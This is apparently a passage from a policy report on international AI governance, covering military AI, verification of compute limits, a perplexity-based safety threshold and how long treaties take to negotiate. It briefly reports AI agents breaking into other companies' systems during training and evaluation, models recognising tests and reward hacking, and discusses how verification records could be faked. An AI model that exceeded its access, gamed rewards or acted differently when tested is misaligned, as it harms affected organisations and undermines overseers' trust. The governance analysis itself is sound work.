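The main civilian processes leave out military AI. None of the four AI summit declarations sets rules for it, the Scientific Panel's mandate excludes it, and the Bridgetown summit did not cover it. Leaving it out makes agreement easier, since governments do not have to discuss their armed forces. But armies can use the same frontier models as businesses, and a model that escapes control is no less dangerous when a defence ministry is running it.

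The autonomous weapons talks cover only some military uses of AI. Armies also use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets that an officer then approves.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the wider field of military AI, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. About as many, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. All three texts are voluntary, so fear of legal duties cannot explain the falling support.

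The UN held its first meeting on military AI, a three-day "informal exchange", in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States and Russia had both opposed the resolution that led to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Another resolution in 2025 demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine nuclear powers voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

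## Designs for an AI agency and the checking of compliance

Researchers have designed AI institutions in far more detail than governments have. The leaders behind the Call for Control asked UN members to consider founding one but did not say who would run it or whether it would have inspectors. Published designs answer these questions differently, depending on whether the institution would certify countries, inspect laboratories, build AI itself or stop others from building it:

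| Design | Members | What it could order | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | A core group, then any state that meets the standard | Nothing directly, but it could refuse a country's certificate | Members ban their AI products and may stop selling them chips |
| Inspectorate | States that accept inspections | Access to sites; governments act on violations | No inspections, unless members make chip sales depend on joining |
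| Joint developer | Mid-sized AI powers | How its own models are built and licensed | No guaranteed access to the models |
| Treaty to halt training | The United States and China, then nearly all states | A stop to training runs; the transfer of chips to monitored sites | No AI chips, sanctions, possibly pre-emptive action |

### Certifying countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the American regulator can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet the agency's standards. China and the EU have similar rules, so governments that want their airlines to fly to these markets have a strong reason to comply.

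*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes copying this arrangement. National regulators would license and inspect companies, and an International AI Organization would certify that each country's rules meet a minimum standard and that its regulator enforces them. Members would ban imports of products whose AI comes from uncertified countries.

Certification could require members to ban trade with any country that breaks the rules. Normally, each government decides whether to punish a violator and would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certificate, so punishment would become the default. The drawback is that if one major market left, others might quickly follow.

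*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the scheme. The choice of players matters because a group without the United States and China could punish those two countries only by giving up most of the best models, which might hurt the group's own businesses more than the developers. Border officials also can't stop software as easily as they can stop an aircraft.

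The founders would need a common standard too. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), almost all twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar terms. But only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose models with a numerical threshold. Most others rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces, so a certifier would have trouble telling whether two countries' rules cover the same model.

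### Inspecting laboratories

An inspectorate like the IAEA would send its own staff to check what governments and companies declare. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such rules for AI. It borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development.

The main advantage of international inspection over certification is independence. The United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese regulator's word that a Chinese laboratory was keeping to a limit, but it might accept a report from an international team that included Americans.

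A team sent to check compliance could also learn secrets. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. The established nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping others from getting the bomb, but the leading AI powers have less in common because each worries mostly about the other.

Seats on the board would also cause conflict. The IAEA guarantees seats to the ten countries that its outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule could reassure the United States and China, but countries without frontier developers might see it as proof that the body serves the countries it should control.

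### Building AI together

Bengio and others want mid-sized countries to pool their resources and develop frontier models themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the EU has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Countries without their own frontier models can either depend on foreign ones, whose suppliers may restrict access, or use less AI and fall behind.

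Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences to the models, possibly in proportion to what they put in. The physics laboratory CERN is one precedent. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will rise in cost from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading computer cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. Few mid-sized countries could pay these costs on their own.

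The evidence that the talent is available is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone who comes from such a country, even someone who has worked in California for decades and has no plans to leave.

The partnership would have no authority over other developers. Its founders could commit it to responsible development, and under the blueprint, competition for researchers is meant to push other laboratories in the same direction. But the partnership would also add a competitor at the frontier, with members who joined because they feared falling behind. It would still need American chips for now. The plan is more convincing as a way to gain independence and bargaining power than to make AI safe.

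### Halting large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the institute's draft treaty, which would ban training that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Near-frontier models of 2025 were already trained with more than that, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3×10^24.

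Developers could still train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but only with approved methods. They would have to submit their code and data for review and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They could use up to 10^23 operations to further train models that existed before the treaty. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because either could make the limits useless.

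The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and could admit other members. A technical body would run the system. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The council would also have to approve every inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so either power could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a host cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The draft partly makes up for this veto by having both powers run their own verification, including through their intelligence services.

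Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose to work towards it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence.

### From operations to chips

A limit on computing operations is easier to picture in terms of chips and days. Suppose a rule applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. Training never uses all of that, so assume 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

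10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with 100,000 chips would therefore reach the threshold in 29 days. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s in October 2025. If these countries could link all their chips efficiently, they would reach the threshold in 37 days, which supports the claim that a partnership could train very large models.

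Inspectors would have a fairly good chance of noticing a project on this scale, but they would have to watch it closely. The same 100,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's much lower limit of 10^24 in about seven hours, so monthly visits would be of little use.

### How verification could work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared chips do what their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. Some of the methods are ready to use, and others still need years of work:

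| Method | What it can reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where large clusters are | Possible now, though chips already sold are hard to find |
| Data centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Possible now if governments agree |
| Records made by the chips | What the chips computed | Some security features exist; needs research |
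| Monitors on cables and power supplies | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs research, manufacturing and trials |
| On-site testing of models | What a model can do | Exists where companies consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Possible now, but reliability is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and purchases | Exists, but states are reluctant to share it |

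The draft treaty's chip register gives each state 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state would list locations and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. To track older ones, governments would have to combine sales records, electricity use and intelligence.

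Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can limit what the owners do with them. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. If inspectors allow only slow connections, owners can still run models for customers but cannot easily train large ones.

Another approach is to audit the computation. The owner saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick a few of these intervals at random and repeat the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If they get the same result, the record for that interval is probably genuine. They then add up all the declared computation and compare it with what the chips could have done, which they estimate from power use.

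This comparison has the same weakness as plutonium accounting at a large plant. In 30 days, 100,000 chips can perform about 10^26 operations. If the inspectors' estimate is off by 1 percent, they could miss 10^24 operations, enough for a training run at the draft treaty's limit. An owner could also hide other work by reporting wasteful calculations that the chips never ran. Baker and colleagues list tests for faked records as an unsolved research problem.

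Chips that keep their own records could make errors less likely. Some chips already have security features that could help, such as checks on the software they load, but China would have to trust an American manufacturer's design. Baker and colleagues think cheats will be able to evade both chip-based methods and external monitors until researchers make substantial progress.

A training run can stay within a compute limit and still produce a dangerous model, so on-site testing examines the model itself. Britain's institute already tests models with companies' consent. An international inspector would also need proof that the model being tested was the one the company used elsewhere.

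Employees can report violations that inspections of hardware may miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. Their draft would cancel secrecy agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to those who do. Such a programme needs no new technology, but it works only if someone in the project knows about the violation and is willing to talk.

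Intelligence services could search for hidden sites without anyone's cooperation. But if an agency relied on them, small countries would depend on evidence from the United States or China that they could rarely check.

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold would lose its usefulness even with perfect counting, because training keeps getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7×10^25 next year, and 100,000 chips could train it in less than five days. After two years, about 2,800 chips could train it in 29 days.

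Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, in which the number of operations needed for an equivalent model falls to a third each year. The threshold then becomes outdated more slowly, but after two years an equivalent model still needs only a ninth of the operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of its Claude models of that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that threshold would not have covered these models. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates might have wrongly assumed that the rule covered them.

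The count must also include the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index of model abilities accelerated by about 90 percent in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a form of this later training in which developers reward a model for good results.

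Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more ordinary businesses. Compute is still useful as an early warning because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A sensible rule could use compute to decide which projects must notify a regulator, and tests of the finished model to decide whether the developer may release it.

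### The perplexity proposal

Models increasingly recognise tests of their abilities, and evaluators may not think to test for a new danger. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a more general measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The more probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the lower its perplexity and the better its predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of –ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent would score 0.99, and one that always gave it 50 percent would score 0.69.

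In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw dramatic new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models scoring below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

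Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a set score until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

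One advantage of limiting perplexity rather than the number of training operations is that more efficient training does not make the limit obsolete. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a sixth of the computation, its perplexity will be about the same.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

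OpenAI's data support the first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of later training and step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit would have treated the two as roughly equal.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is also serious, since more of this training could encourage the reward hacking that the Scientific Panel described.

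Laboratories would also have trouble comparing their scores, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, one developer's software might split a text into 250 tokens, with its model scoring 0.8 on each, for a total of 200. Another's might split the same text into 200 tokens, with its model scoring 1.0 on each, also for a total of 200. The two models predict the text equally well, but the first appears better because its score per token is lower. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the text.

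Choosing the text is harder. The Vanguard USA reported that OpenAI tests its models on its internal computer code, which its rivals don't have. A neutral body would need a text that no developer could train on and access to every model's probabilities.

Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki conceded, including that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity score. As models approach it, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability, so regulators would have to set limits very precisely just when mistakes were most dangerous. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. For now, perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to retest a model than as a limit by itself.

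### Objections to a strong agency

An agency powerful enough to stop AI projects could also learn companies' secrets, keep track of researchers and favour the governments that control it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. The draft treaty applies above 16 chips and lets inspectors monitor researchers' employment, so it would interfere in many more people's work.

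Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but less persuasive to a government that doubts the forecast, or one that would have to follow rules that Washington and Beijing could change without its consent.

The companies and states that an agency regulates may also try to capture it. Large developers have the experts to help write the rules and can afford licences that would burden a small competitor. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides votes equally among environmental, social and economic groups. Dividing an AI agency's votes in a similar way would make capture by industry harder, but it would not stop a powerful state from leaving after losing a vote.

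A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The draft treaty allows existing models to stay in use and lets the technical body exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but much of what AI might contribute to science would be delayed, possibly for decades. The draft justifies the halt on the grounds that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. There is no agreed way to estimate that chance, so the argument for mandatory tests, which would sacrifice far less, is easier to accept than the argument for a halt.

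The most practical objection is that honest countries would stop while others continued in secret. Large projects are difficult to hide today because they need so many chips, so much electricity and so many skilled people. But if the computation needed for training falls threefold or sixfold a year, smaller and smaller sites become dangerous. The draft would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should act before the technology spreads further. For the same reason, a treaty based on counting chips would be unlikely to remain effective for decades unless the research ban worked too.

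## How fast treaties are made and how often they work

An AI treaty based on counting chips or computation would lose some of its value while governments were still negotiating it. Earlier treaties give a rough idea of how long negotiations might take. Times in the table run from the first formal proposal or the decision to negotiate. The last column shows how many times the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double in the same period, at the Scientific Panel's rate of once every four to seven months.

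| Treaty | First formal step | Text adopted | In force | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 5 | About 1 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 29 | 4–7 |
| UN climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 39 | 6–10 |
| Cluster munitions ban | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | 42 | 6–11 |
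| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 43 | 6–11 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 46 | 7–12 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 59 | 8–15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | December 1971 | March 1975 | 79 | 11–20 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 80 | 11–20 |
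| Cybercrime convention | February 1997 | November 2001 | July 2004 | 89 | 13–22 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 118 | 17–30 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 137 | 20–34 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 301 | 43–75 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | Not confirmed | 17 so far | 2–4 |
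| Council of Europe AI convention | July 2019 | May 2024 | Not yet | 89 so far | 13–22 |
| Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | 395 so far | 56–99 |

The median time for the 13 treaties known to be in force is 59 months. Even the Montreal Protocol, a fairly quick success, entered into force 46 months after the Vienna Convention was signed. If the trend in the length of tasks AI agents can complete continued for 46 months, an agent that could complete a one-hour task at the start could complete a task of between 95 and 2,900 hours by the end. That range is too wide to plan with, and nobody knows whether the trend will last four years.

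Guterres's one-year deadline from Bridgetown allows for two or three doublings. Few treaties have even reached an agreed text within a year, but he is asking for a non-binding framework, which leaves less to negotiate.

Some of the start dates are debatable. Ireland proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union put forward their own drafts only in 1965, and the treaty took less than five years from then. The durations also make diplomacy look faster than it is, because they exclude talks that produced no treaty, such as those on inspections for biological weapons.

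### What the doubling time leaves out

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI showed that the length of task an AI agent can complete about half the time doubled every 6.6 months up to October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. The figures come from METR, which measures the length of software and research tasks by timing human experts on them. Succeeding half the time is impressive in a test but not reliable enough for running a power station. The figures do not measure how dangerous a model is, how many people use it or how good its safeguards are.

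It also doesn't show how quickly a law becomes outdated, which depends on how the law is written. A duty to report serious AI incidents could last as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, which also covers future chemicals. A treaty based on a compute threshold needs either fast negotiations or an easy way to change the threshold.

A treaty made quickly is also of little use if it doesn't address the problem it was meant to solve. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that eight of the twenty had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but that none of them took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

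### The convention written after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn one another of such accidents, and it entered into force on 27 October.

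Experts from 62 countries drafted it in five weeks, along with a second treaty on emergency assistance, according to the IAEA. They could build on voluntary guidelines the agency had issued in 1985 on which events to report and what information to exchange. Governments also had strong reasons to hurry. All of them wanted warning of an approaching radioactive cloud, and those with reactors needed to win back public trust. The IAEA's record shows that one delegate told the conference the future of the nuclear industry was at stake.

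The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents had unusually easy conditions for entry into force. It needed only three states, and a state could bind itself by signing, without ratification (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Three states accepted it on the day it was adopted, so it was due to enter into force 30 days later, according to the IAEA circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

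Under the Early Notification Convention, a state that has a nuclear accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the make-up and height of the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Each party keeps a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The convention has 136 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

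The drafters saved time by leaving out most of what governments would have fought over:

- The duty covers only releases that may cross a border and matter for safety in another state. Reporting other accidents is optional.
- It does not cover nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers instead pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.
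- There are no inspections, penalties or rules on compensation, and a state can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice.
- Nothing in the text makes reactors safer. Governments adopted a binding treaty on that only in 1994.

The country where an accident happens is also the first to judge whether it has to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

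An AI convention could be just as short, and the 1985 guidelines could serve as a model for preparing it. If governments agreed now on what counts as a serious incident and what a report should contain, negotiators would have a draft ready when political interest peaked. Neighbouring countries can measure nuclear fallout, but an AI incident may leave no trace outside the company, so the convention would depend on domestic reporting rules, as would the channel between Washington and Beijing. The nuclear convention is a poor precedent for dealing with irreversible harm because it came only after the disaster.

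### Do treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the quantitative research on treaties among more than two countries. The team screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Results from 82 of these could be combined, giving 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. The team had published its plan beforehand in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, including comparisons by policy area and type of enforcement, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a striking result.

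Only treaties on trade and finance had measurable success. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not, on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour, had the worst results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them.

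Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to achieve less, possibly because each additional government wants something weakened.

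This is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and meetings. It is more encouraging for rules backed by market access, such as the EU's AI Act or the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

The result does not settle how well treaties work in general. To combine studies of very different things, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how confidently a study can rule out chance, not how much the treaty achieved. If two treaties each reduce a problem by 2 percent, a study with a standard error of 2 points gives a Z of 1, which could easily be chance. A study with 16 times as much data might have a standard error of 0.5 points and give a Z of 4. Economists have plenty of trade data, while researchers on secret weapons programmes have very little, so part of the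 gap between trade and security treaties may come from this difference in data. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties may not have had enough rigorous study.

Governments also choose which treaties to join. A useless treaty can look effective if most of its members would have obeyed it anyway, and a useful one can look harmful if the countries with the worst problems join. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that this selection is a difficulty but argue that a treaty can attract willing states and still change what they do. The same difficulty affects the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply.

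It is hard to measure how well the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works because there is only one such treaty, nearly every country belongs to it, and few countries have ever tried to build a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* compares 13 quantitative studies of the treaty that reached different results, and examines whether statistics can isolate its effect at all.

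Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none from entry into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by shaping what governments regard as normal, but it could also mean that governments sign once they have already decided to change. If Hoffman is right, the date of adoption matters more than the date of entry into force. The relevant median wait for the 13 treaties is then 34 months rather than 59, which is still long enough for five to nine doublings.

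### Ways to save time

States can apply a treaty provisionally, before it binds them. The 1986 convention let any signatory do so by declaration, and most countries with nuclear power plants promised to observe it during the month before it took effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which had two of the largest beneficial effects in Hoffman's review, never formally entered into force, but governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application would help less with AI at first, because many governments would still have to pass a law before they could give orders to a company.

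Some treaties put technical details in an annex, which members can change without a new ratification, much like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in England, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to agree to add the family of poisons used to the convention's strictest list, and the change took effect about six months later. Any change to the 1986 convention, however, requires a two-thirds majority and a new protocol, which binds only the states that accept it.

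An annex saves time only if governments have already settled the main dispute. They adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the benefits from them, to a later annex. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and negotiators were still working on it when *Global Health Governance and the WHO Pandemic Agreement* analysed the text.

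Voluntary standards can become law, as the IAEA's guidelines did within about two years. The Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards, was voluntary for three decades. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization member that sets stricter food safety rules than the Codex has had to justify them scientifically. Europe and California have begun to turn companies' AI safety frameworks into law, including their vague wording.

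*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines several of these methods. It proposes a treaty under which models above a compute threshold would need audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments could start on some measures at once and adapt the rest as research improves. The power to pause a company's work would still need full political agreement, and none of these methods can speed that up.

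### The argument that there is no race

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments have more time than the warnings suggest. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is usually slowest, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, which would give ordinary legislation time to work.

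They therefore prefer resilience to limits on who may build powerful models. Better cybersecurity helps against attackers whichever model they use, while strict limits could concentrate power in a few companies. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so their practical proposals overlap with much of what the UN wants.

The Panel's July report partly supports them. It explains that rapid technical progress can coexist with weak productivity figures because companies have to invest in data, skills and new ways of working before output rises. A quarter of the world's people are still offline. But AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, and the report found that the leading AI companies' annual revenue had risen from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion. These figures show quick adoption, but they don't show how soon the economy will change,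 because revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain.

The events of summer 2026 are a more serious problem for the argument. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during training and evaluation, before anyone had adopted the product. Slow adoption does not protect against a failure inside a laboratory, and it gives little protection against a criminal who needs only one capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that basic cybersecurity, which they recommend, would have prevented much of the damage. This is convincing for this incident, but less so for the more capable agents that the Panel worries about.

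Their case is strongest for jobs, education and most business uses, where a government can watch the effects and correct its rules. It is weakest for dangers that arise before an AI system is released or that a single user can cause. Resilience also takes time to build. In low-income countries, which have very few incident response teams, training people and replacing insecure systems could take as long as negotiating a treaty.
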